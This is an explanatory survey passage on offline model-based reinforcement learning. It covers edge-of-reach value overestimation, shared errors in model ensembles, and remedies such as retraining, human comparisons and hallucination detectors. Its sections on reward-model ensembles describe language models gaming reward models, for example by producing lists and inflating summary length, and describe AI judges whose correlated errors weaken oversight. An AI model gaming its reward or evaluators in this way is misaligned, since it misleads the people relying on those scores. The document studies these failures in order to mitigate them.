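Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline learning can fail even with a perfect model, which suggests that model errors are not the main obstacle. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the method unchanged. With no model error, the penalties in MOPO and similar methods become zero, so these methods all become the same algorithm. That algorithm failed completely on most of the D4RL tasks.

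The cause is how these methods estimate value. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. For every simulated step from s to s′, the critic moves its estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take next. The critic is learning from its own estimate at s′, a practice known as bootstrapping. This works if the critic also trains on actions taken at s′, because those steps can correct the estimate there.

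Short rollouts can prevent that correction. Suppose the logs cover the first 10 metres of a corridor, the robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts start at logged positions and last five steps. The robot can reach the 15-metre mark only on the last step of a rollout, so the critic never trains on an action taken there, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call such a state "edge-of-reach".

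If the critic's initial estimate at 15 metres is 500, nothing corrects it. If the corridor contains no rewards and γ is 0.99, the critic then learns a value of 495 at 14 metres, about 490 at 13 metres and about 475 at 10 metres. The policy drives towards a reward that doesn't exist, even though the model has predicted every movement correctly. With a neural network the error can grow, because raising the estimate at 14 metres may also raise the estimate at 15, which raises the next target at 14.

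On one walking task, the critic's estimates grew exponentially during training. To explain such values, the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step. Its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. In a simple test environment, correcting the critic only at edge-of-reach states fixed the failure. This is strong evidence that false predictions did not cause the values to explode.

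Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for disagreement work on these benchmarks mainly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the logged data, where ensemble members also often disagree, so the penalty lowers the critic's inflated values. As the model improves, the members agree more, the penalty shrinks and the inflated values return. A warehouse robot trained in a more accurate simulator could therefore perform worse.

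This weakens the benchmark evidence that disagreement prevents model exploitation, but it doesn't show that exploitation is harmless. The agent that learned to make simulated fireballs vanish was exploiting false dynamics. In the robot arm experiment, both problems may have contributed, because each of the planner's rollouts ended with a critic's estimate, which may also have been unreliable in unfamiliar states.

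Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, directly makes the critic's estimates pessimistic. It performed well on standard benchmarks and continued to work with error-free dynamics. One way to make a critic pessimistic is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate for each action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) points out that this often requires a large ensemble and can confuse randomness in the environment with ignorance about it.

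Chenreddy and Delage also prove that taking the lowest estimate separately for each action amounts to using a box-shaped uncertainty set. The box allows every action to have its lowest value at once, even if no single critic predicts that combination. State-action rectangularity has the same drawback, which let the adversary block both doors with one pallet. Their alternative sets preserve some of the links between the critics' estimates for different actions.

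### Averaging over models with long rollouts

If bootstrapping is the main problem, simulating more steps should reduce it. A target that uses H simulated steps is the discounted sum of H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate at the end. An error in that estimate matters less as the rollout gets longer.

| Rollout length H | Weight on the critic's final estimate at γ = 0.99 | Effect of a false estimate of 500 |
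|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 475 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 263 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 38 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 3 |

Errors in the dynamics have more steps to accumulate in longer rollouts. But Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts, combined with larger penalties, usually improved existing methods. Ni and colleagues later introduced NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts and no penalty.

NEUBAY gives each of 100 learned models equal probability and looks for the policy with the highest average value over them. Each rollout follows one model throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn from experience which kind of model it seems to be in. It can do the same in the real environment. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also trains a pool of 100 models, but it gives each model in an ensemble a probability that it can change.

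NEUBAY still uses disagreement as a safeguard, ending a rollout if it exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the log. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, this doesn't lower the value of the robot's actions, because the critic estimates the value of what would have come next. Ni and colleagues also normalise the signals inside each model, which limits how far a prediction can move the robot in one step. In a HalfCheetah example, predictions diverged within about 10 steps without this normalisation.

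On 21 of the 23 tasks that last 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When rollouts ended above the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, instead of above the maximum, the average D4RL score on the running, hopping and walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic's estimates were far too high in the runs that collapsed. The stricter limit on disagreement therefore made the agent more prone to overestimation, as expected from Sims and colleagues' explanation.

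### When is it worth trying the unseen option?

In the slot-machine experiment, a heavily penalised agent never tried the arm that was missing from the log, while an agent trained for the best average did. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. A delivery through the aisles is worth 1, and a delivery over the ramp is worth 10 on average under model A and −2 under model B.

Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make and no idea which model is right. It could take the ramp for the first ten, then use it for the other 90 if the wheels slipped at most four times. Under A, the wheels slip on 10 percent of crossings, and under B on 70 percent, so the test identifies the right model more than 95 percent of the time, whichever model is right.

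| Policy over 100 deliveries | Expected total under A | Expected total under B |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the aisles | 100 | 100 |
| Test the ramp ten times, then choose | 999 | 57 |

With equal probabilities for A and B, testing has a much higher average. Maximin always takes the aisles, because 100 is better than 57. But under B, the tests involve about seven accidents, and the calculation is valid only if each is no worse than the stated −8. If a single accident could injure a worker or destroy the robot, the owner should not let the robot test. Averaging also gives the wrong answer if the probabilities of A and B are badly wrong, or if neither model is right.

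Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with cautious methods on 33 datasets. The table gives average scores for NEUBAY and the best competing method that also uses a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running, hopping and walking | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running, hopping and walking | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic arm handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
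| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the lower average on all four benchmarks, but it had the best average score so far on seven individual datasets. Only three of those seven gains were statistically significant. These results show that a method without a penalty can be competitive, but they don't establish that it is generally better.

The kind of log mattered more. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets from poor controllers, and on five of the seven datasets that came from better controllers and covered a moderate range of situations. It was among the best on three of the 15 datasets where reasonably good controllers had covered only a narrow range. There is more to gain from trying something else when the old controller is poor. A narrow log from a good controller gives the models less information about the alternatives, and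 staying close to the old behaviour is often enough to do well.

The policy's ability to learn during deployment explains only part of NEUBAY's performance. A version whose policy saw only the current state scored 75.8 on the D4RL tasks, compared with 80.1 for the original, and 66.8 on NeoRL, compared with 64.7. On these two benchmarks, the long rollouts mattered much more than the policy's memory.

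Reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 members to five also lowered its D4RL average to 65.9, whereas Liu and colleagues found little benefit from using more than five members in their filter. This may be because the filter needs only a rough warning, while NEUBAY treats the members as the full range of environments the robot might face.

The fairest comparison between averaging and caution adds a penalty to NEUBAY and keeps the rest of the design the same. To set the penalty, Ni and colleagues divided disagreement by its average in the log and multiplied the result by λ. On the D4RL tasks, a λ of 0.2 left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, but a λ of 1 lowered it to 73.1 and a λ of 5 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on six of eight datasets from poor controllers.

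However, some tasks needed the penalty. On a Hopper dataset from a moderately good controller, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. But on four of the maze datasets, even the smallest penalty lowered the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues could discover these effects by running each policy in the real environment, and they tuned two other settings for each dataset in the same way. The warehouse owner's logs come from a cautious controller and cover few loaded crossings of the ramp, which is a reason to use a penalty, but the owner can't tell from the logs how large it should be.

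## When do errors that all models share defeat worst-case planning?

Raising the penalty for disagreement helps only where the models disagree. If every model overrates an action by about the same amount, their predictions lie close together, and a cautious planner treats the action as safe.

### What the lowest prediction leaves in

Split the value that each ensemble member predicts for an action into three parts:

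vᵢ = v* + c + uᵢ

Here v* is the action's true value. The shared error, c, is the average error that would remain no matter how many members the owner trained the same way. The individual error, uᵢ, is member i's error minus that average.

A maximin planner scores the action by its lowest prediction. Since v* and c are the same for every member, they come out of the minimum:

min over i of vᵢ = v* + c + min over i of uᵢ

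Taking the minimum selects the lowest individual error but doesn't reduce the shared error c. If the individual errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest of five is 0.23 below zero on average. With c = 2, the planner still overrates the action by 1.77 on average, and adding members helps very little. This derivation and its figures follow from the definitions and don't come from a published paper.

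| Members | Average amount the minimum removes | Overestimate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.35 |

Removing the whole overestimate this way would take more than 10²² members. The minimum offsets much more of it when the individual errors are larger. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.2, the lowest of five errors would average 2.33 below zero, which more than offsets c. In general, five members offset a shared error of up to about 1.16 times the individual standard deviation.

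The softer forms of caution have the same weakness. Adding c to every prediction raises the mean by c and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a planner that subtracts λ standard deviations would need a λ of about 12 to offset the error in this example. Under Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy penalty, the penalized estimate also rises by c, whatever the value of θ.

### An action that every rule prefers

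Five ensemble members earlier predicted the returns of two actions, X and Y. Add a third action, Z, that is really worth 3.

| Action | Members' predictions | Mean | Worst member | SD | Mean − 0.5 SD | Mean − 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.63 | 9.68 | 9.37 |
| Y | 14, 15, 6, 13, 12 | 12 | 6 | 3.16 | 10.42 | 8.84 |
| Z | 20, 20, 21, 19, 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.63 | 19.68 | 19.37 |

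Z has the best score in every column where a higher number is better. The predictions for Z are exactly 10 above those for X, so the two actions have the same spread, and no value of λ makes the planner prefer X. A rule that halts where the members disagree treats X and Z alike. Minimax regret also picks Z, because Z has the highest value under every member and so has no regret. If the true value of X is 10, the robot loses 7 each time it chooses Z.

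Z could be a run through the resurfaced aisles, where the old logs make every member confident that the cart will grip.

An equal error on every action would leave the ranking unchanged, so the harm comes from Z's shared error being larger than X's.

### How many models is an ensemble worth?

The closest mathematical treatment comes from work on scoring text. Developers often use language models or trained networks called reward models as judges, which score answers in place of human raters. A system that searches for the highest-scoring answer is much like a planner that searches for the highest-valued policy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what happens to the errors of several such judges when the system averages their scores.

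Suppose J judges each have an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of their total error has J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

σ² × [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

J independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

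With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or 1.47. As J grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds 1.67.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the shared and individual errors are independent of each other, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the shared part. A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually high. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the test, whereas independent errors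 would have produced fewer than one such item.

The same algebra shows why disagreement is a poor guide to total error. The variance of the mean error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, but the average squared disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which doesn't include the shared error c. For example, one five-member ensemble might have a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while another has no shared error and individual errors with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of disagreement is ten times as large in the second ensemble, yet its mean is typically wrong by about 0.9, compared with 2.0 for the first.

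### Why the predictions can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed only from the members' predictions can detect c, even one more sophisticated than the standard deviation. Given any set of true values and shared errors that fits the predictions, we can choose a number h for each action, add it to the action's true value and subtract it from the shared error. This leaves the predictions unchanged because they are the sum of the two.

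For action Z, the five predictions fit a true value of 3 with a shared error of 17. They fit a true value of 20 with no shared error equally well. Any calculation based on the predictions gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. (The formal version requires h to average zero over the candidates, because the paper defines these errors to average zero.)

Under the proof, shared errors can still be addressed with evidence from outside the ensemble or with extra assumptions about how the errors arise. How much an assumption helps depends on how well it fits the case. CARE, a 2026 method, models hidden factors that influence several judges at once, but in Afrin and Shihab's test it chose correct answers no more often than plain averaging did.

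### What a longer search does to a shared error

The optimizer's curse makes the winner's score too high even when errors average zero, and ensembles reduce it only to the extent that their members' errors cancel. Suppose a planner scores K candidates by the ensemble mean and picks the highest. If v is the variance of the mean error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner is overrated on average by at most

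√(2v × ln K)

The table gives this limit for members whose errors each have a variance of 1.

| Ensemble | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Five models, correlation 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Five models, independent | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Five independent models tested on a million candidates do better than an unlimited number of correlated models tested on a thousand. These comparisons use upper limits, which are fairly close to the average for normal errors. With one model and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.7 and the average given earlier is 3.2.

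Averaging also changes the makeup of the winner's error. If all the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.6, the shared part makes up on average 60 percent of the winner's overrating with one model and 88 percent with five, because averaging removes most of the individual part. The overrating is smaller with five models, but disagreement between them reveals a smaller share of it.

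Training a policy is a harder test than picking the best of K fixed candidates, because each new policy depends on what scored well before. The theorem still holds if each new candidate's errors behave as before, given everything the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail when a policy keeps training against its judges. A planner that has found a region where the model's estimates are all too high will propose more candidates from that region.

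### Where shared errors come from

Models trained on the same log share its gaps. For example, no crates were lost in the 15 loaded attempts on the ramp, so the log has no examples of that failure. The missing data on the new aisle floor is harder to notice, because the aisles themselves appear thousands of times in the old logs.

A hidden cause can bias every member's predictions even when the data are plentiful and the warehouse never changes. Suppose the old controller sent loaded carts over the ramp only when a floor sensor read "dry", and the logs don't include the sensor's readings. The wheels slip on 5 percent of dry crossings and 80 percent of wet ones, and the ramp is dry a quarter of the time. The logs show a slip rate of 5 percent, which makes a crossing worth 11 at the earlier payoffs of 12 and −8. A new policy that crosses in all conditions will slip about 61 percent of the time,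 so a crossing is really worth −0.25, less than a trip through the aisles. More logs from the old controller would only bring the members' estimates closer to 5 percent, and an uncertainty set built from counts would shrink around the same wrong number.

The designer's own choices can also cause shared errors. If the state leaves out the height of the load, no member can learn that tall loads tip over on corners, however many seeds the designer tries. Networks of the same kind may also extend a trend beyond the data in the same way. A cart's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so if the networks all extend the trend from slow runs linearly, they will all underestimate the distance a fast cart needs to stop. Sharing part of the network, as the members of the four-legged robot's world model did, makes this worse.

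Members can also inherit shared errors from pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before it is trained for a particular task. Experiments with reward models give the best evidence on this.

### Reward models with the same weaknesses

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. Developers then train a language model to earn high predicted ratings, so the language model can exploit errors in the reward model, just as a planner can exploit errors in a world model. Two experiments from 2023 led to different conclusions about whether an ensemble of reward models prevents this.

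In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data, with different random seeds. They looked for overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls. They measured true quality with a much larger "gold" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. In one version, they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

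In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and reward models are used to pick one. Scoring each answer by its lowest rating prevented overoptimisation at every n tested, up to 12,500, whether or not some labels were reversed. Subtracting a multiple of the ratings' variance from their average also prevented it, but using the average alone failed when some labels were reversed. When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning instead, using the lowest rating reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model, about a twentieth of that needed with a single reward model.

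Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, tested whether more varied members would help. They pretrained five networks from scratch, each with a different seed and a different sample of the same body of text, then trained each one five times on the ratings, a step called fine-tuning. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members differed in pretraining and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

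The extra variety helped on a task of summarising Reddit posts. Each set-up selected from candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selections with the original model's summaries. The selections won 90 percent of the time for the ensemble with varied pretraining, 87.3 percent for the ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for a single reward model.

Even so, reinforcement learning produced five kinds of distorted output that the more varied ensemble didn't prevent:

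- In a dialogue task, about half of all answers became lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human ratings data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
- Those summaries also left out most of the numbers.

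Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes. Lists were about equally common among the answers that people had preferred and rejected, so the bias towards them didn't come from a simple pattern in the ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the language model far from the rated examples, to where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

Coste and colleagues' ensemble was of the less varied kind, so diversity can't explain their better result. A more likely reason is how they defined true quality. Their gold model both supplied the labels and scored the outcome, so if it gave long answers higher scores, they counted as better and the bias couldn't appear as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human ratings and examined the outputs directly.

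The amount of optimisation also differed. Selecting among 12,500 answers can only return an answer the original model might have written, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained roughly until the results stopped changing, while Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed 3,000 steps. A stable gold score doesn't rule out the kind of distortions that Eisenstein and colleagues found by inspection. On their tasks, taking the lowest rating was generally worse than averaging, as expected if the ensemble members' remaining errors were mostly shared.

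Both experiments used networks that are small and old by current standards. Afrin and Shihab ran a newer comparison with five reward models, which chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average. No method of combining their scores, including taking the lowest, chose correct answers significantly more often than averaging them. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems.

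Researchers still develop worst-case methods that depend on models' errors being independent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains each ensemble member on a different part of the data, treats each as an independent estimate of the true reward, and takes the lowest estimate. Splitting the data makes some of the members' errors less alike, but every part still comes from the same raters, with the same biases.

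### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers tested the assumption that errors are independent decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Like a disagreement threshold, this check catches an error only if the programs don't both make it.

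In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

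Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers were students who had worked separately, and the programs that failed together often came from different universities.

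Knight and Leveson's two explanations for shared errors also fit learned models. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so different people make the same mistakes there. Testing may also remove unusual faults more readily than common ones, so the faults that survive are mostly shared. Keeping the ensemble members that do best on held-out logs might filter errors in a similar way.

Knight and Leveson were careful about the limits of their result, which came from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that a calculation based on independence overstates the reliability of using several versions, not that using several versions is useless. Programs that failed together also didn't necessarily give the same wrong output. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson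 Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

The cost of writing several versions of a program used to limit N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification.

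### The same wrong answers from different companies

Language models from different companies also share errors, though they might seem more independent than five networks trained in one laboratory. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

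Two models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both accurate. The effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

Raw agreement can exaggerate how similar accurate models are. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and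 found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse this trend.

The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

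That last figure matters more than the vote for worst-case planning, which needs just one member to give a bad action a low score. The average correlation between pairs of models estimates it poorly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, every model was wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlation implied. On multiple-choice questions, the models were almost never all wrong, probably because at least one of so many is likely to pick the right option.

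None of these studies tested world models for robots, so they don't show how large those models' shared errors are. They do show that models developed separately can still make the same mistakes. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds has far less variety than a group of models from competing companies.

### When the worst case still helps

Suppose a planner compares a bad action Z with a better action X, and the members' individual errors are about equally spread for both. The individual parts then roughly cancel in the comparison, and the planner wrongly picks Z if

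c(Z) − c(X) > v*(X) − v*(Z)

Worst-case planning fails when the ensemble's shared overrating of the bad action, relative to the good one, exceeds the true difference in their values. In the earlier example, where X is really worth 10, that overrating is 17 and the true difference is 7. The search also has to find such an action, which is less likely when the planner compares only a few finished controllers.

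Taking the lowest prediction is still useful when the members mostly make different errors. They did so for action Y if the third member was right, and probably also in the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on partly reversed labels. More generally, it works if at least one member doesn't overrate the bad action by enough to change the choice. If all members are too pessimistic, the robot misses some opportunities, but the error doesn't lead it into danger.

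Worst-case planning also keeps its containment guarantee whenever the uncertainty set includes the true dynamics, even if the ensemble's members are very similar. A designer could therefore try to enlarge the set by subtracting a margin for shared error from each prediction. Subtracting 17 from both X and Z leaves Z ahead, so the margin has to be larger for actions whose shared error could be larger. The designer can't identify those actions from the members' predictions and needs other information, such as which aisles have a new floor.

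## What protects a planner against errors that every model shares?

Comparing the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error that they all make. A designer can look for evidence outside the ensemble, such as real trials or human judgement, or use a planner whose caution doesn't depend on disagreement among the members.

### Retraining on what the new policy does

Real trials of the new policy give the most direct evidence. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their world model, a video generator, predicts what the camera will show after each movement. They trained it on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy and used it to improve that policy. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrained the world model on them and continued improving the policy in the corrected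 model.

The table gives average success rates on 20 simulated tabletop tasks, where a physics simulator stands in for the real environment.

| Data used to train the world model | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

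A thousand more attempts by the old policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand by the new policy added 6.7. This fits the view that more data of the same kind does not correct shared errors, though the comparison has no error bars. Before the retraining, success inside the model kept rising while success in the simulator lagged, but afterwards the two moved more closely.

The full method also keeps rollouts short, for the same reason a safe horizon does, by starting many of them near the moments where the original policy usually fails. Without these starting points, the success rate was 79.7 percent. In tests on two physical robot arms, with 30 trials per task, the full method raised average success from 51.1 to 80.0 percent on one and from 15.5 to 28.9 percent on the other, but those trials don't isolate the effect of retraining.

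Retraining on data from the new policy can correct any shared error that affects that policy's results, even if the cause is hidden. In the example of the unrecorded floor sensor, ten crossings would almost certainly show that the new policy slips far more often than expected from the old logs. Rare failures are harder to find. If an accident happens on one trip in 1,000 on average, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 trips will include no accidents.

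The correction also applies mainly to situations that the retrained policy has just visited. Further training can lead the policy to new errors, and Jiang and colleagues give no bound on how far it may fall short of the best policy for the real environment. For the warehouse owner, the main objection is that someone has to let an unproven robot make the trips to collect the evidence.

### Asking people which rollout looks real

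People can recognise some false predictions without a real trial. In *RENEW*, a person compares two imagined rollouts and chooses the more physically realistic one. The method then adjusts the world model to make the chosen rollout more likely.

Let ℓ(σ) be the log-probability that the model gives to a rollout σ, which is the sum of log P̂(s′ | s, a) over its steps. The method assumes that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

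1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

Suppose the model gives a log-probability of −2 to a rollout that passes through a wall and −5 to one that goes around it. The formula then predicts only a 5 percent chance that a person will prefer the rollout that goes around the wall. When the person does prefer it, training raises its probability relative to the other's.

The wording of the question matters because a person asked which rollout is better at the task may choose the one that goes through the wall, since it arrives sooner. That answer would reinforce the exploitation of the model's error.

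A person's answer contains much less information than a real transition. A model trained from scratch needed around a million comparisons to reach errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. The table shows how often models of simple mazes predicted the next state correctly before and after 1,600 comparisons. With "random questions", the rollouts started from randomly chosen states. *RENEW* chooses each starting state with probability proportional to the ensemble's disagreement there.

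| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random starting states made the model slightly worse, while the same number chosen by disagreement improved it.

However, choosing questions by disagreement directs them away from shared errors. Suppose a warehouse model has 1,000 states, and the ensemble's disagreement at one badly mispredicted state is a tenth of the average. Of 1,600 questions, about 1.6 would start from that state if states were chosen at random, but only about 0.16 would if they were chosen in proportion to disagreement. A designer worried about shared errors should therefore reserve some questions for random states, or for states where the planner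 predicts unusually high rewards.

The experiments also used a program that knew the true next state, rather than human judges, to answer every question, so the results are an upper limit on what people could achieve with the same number of answers. The tests measured prediction accuracy and disagreement, so they don't show how much better a policy would perform after training in the repaired model.

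People would probably notice carts that pass through shelves, but they couldn't tell from a single rollout that a slip rate should be 40 percent instead of 2 percent. They can also share the models' mistake. Someone who hasn't heard about the new floor would find it realistic for a loaded cart to grip.

### A second network that looks for false predictions

A trained detector could replace the person. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise when a video world model hallucinates, meaning that it shows something that would not really happen. To make training examples, they gave the world model actions from recorded attempts, both successful and failed, and compared its predicted frames with the camera's recordings. They combined four measures, covering visual features, depth, movement and image quality, into a hallucination score. The detector learns to predict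 this score from the predicted frames, the actions and two earlier images, so it can also score rollouts that have no real recording.

During policy training, the method reduces the reward R for each short stretch of a rollout to

(1 − αH) × R

where H is the average hallucination score, between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 short clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. In random pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful clip, the detector scored the hallucinated clip higher 94 percent of the time (95 percent interval: 86 to 99). A measure of image quality alone identified the hallucinated clip only 31 percent of the time, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones.

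For recorded actions, the detector can learn about an error even if every world model makes it, because its training scores come from real outcomes. But it has no examples of what happens when a policy takes an action that nobody has recorded. If the log contains no loaded crossings of the ramp, the detector has to extrapolate, just as the world model does. The human test doesn't settle whether the detector shares the world model's errors on unrecorded actions, since its clips also came from attempts with known outcomes. A policy that trains against the detector could also learn to produce false successes that the detector misses.

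Even when the hallucination score correctly identifies a false success, the penalty may have little effect. With α at 0.3, a false success with the maximum score still earns 0.7, while a failure earns 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the successes in the group have the same hallucination score, this step cancels the penalty, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 lead to the same update as 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. The penalty works only when the successes have different scores, so it gives little protection against an error that affects every success equally.

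With α at 0.3, adding the detector raised the success rate from 69.2 to 77.2 percent on one group of simulated tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 percent on a second, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 percent on a third. With a stronger penalty, α at 1, the success rate on the third group was 66.2 percent. The paper is inconsistent about whether α was tuned for each group, but its main results match a fixed value of 0.3.

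On a real robot, the policy trained with the detector succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for Jiang and colleagues' method without its retraining step and 27 for the original policy. Differences of three to five successes could easily be due to chance. These experiments also do not show whether a detector adds anything once the world model has been trained on data from the new policy.

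### Measuring quality twice

Knowing the size of the shared error would help in choosing a remedy, but held-out logs can't reveal it if the world changed after the logs ended. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides the disagreement between value networks by the size of their errors on a held-out part of the log. This can correct the scale of the disagreement, but the held-out part has the same gaps and hidden causes as the rest of the log.

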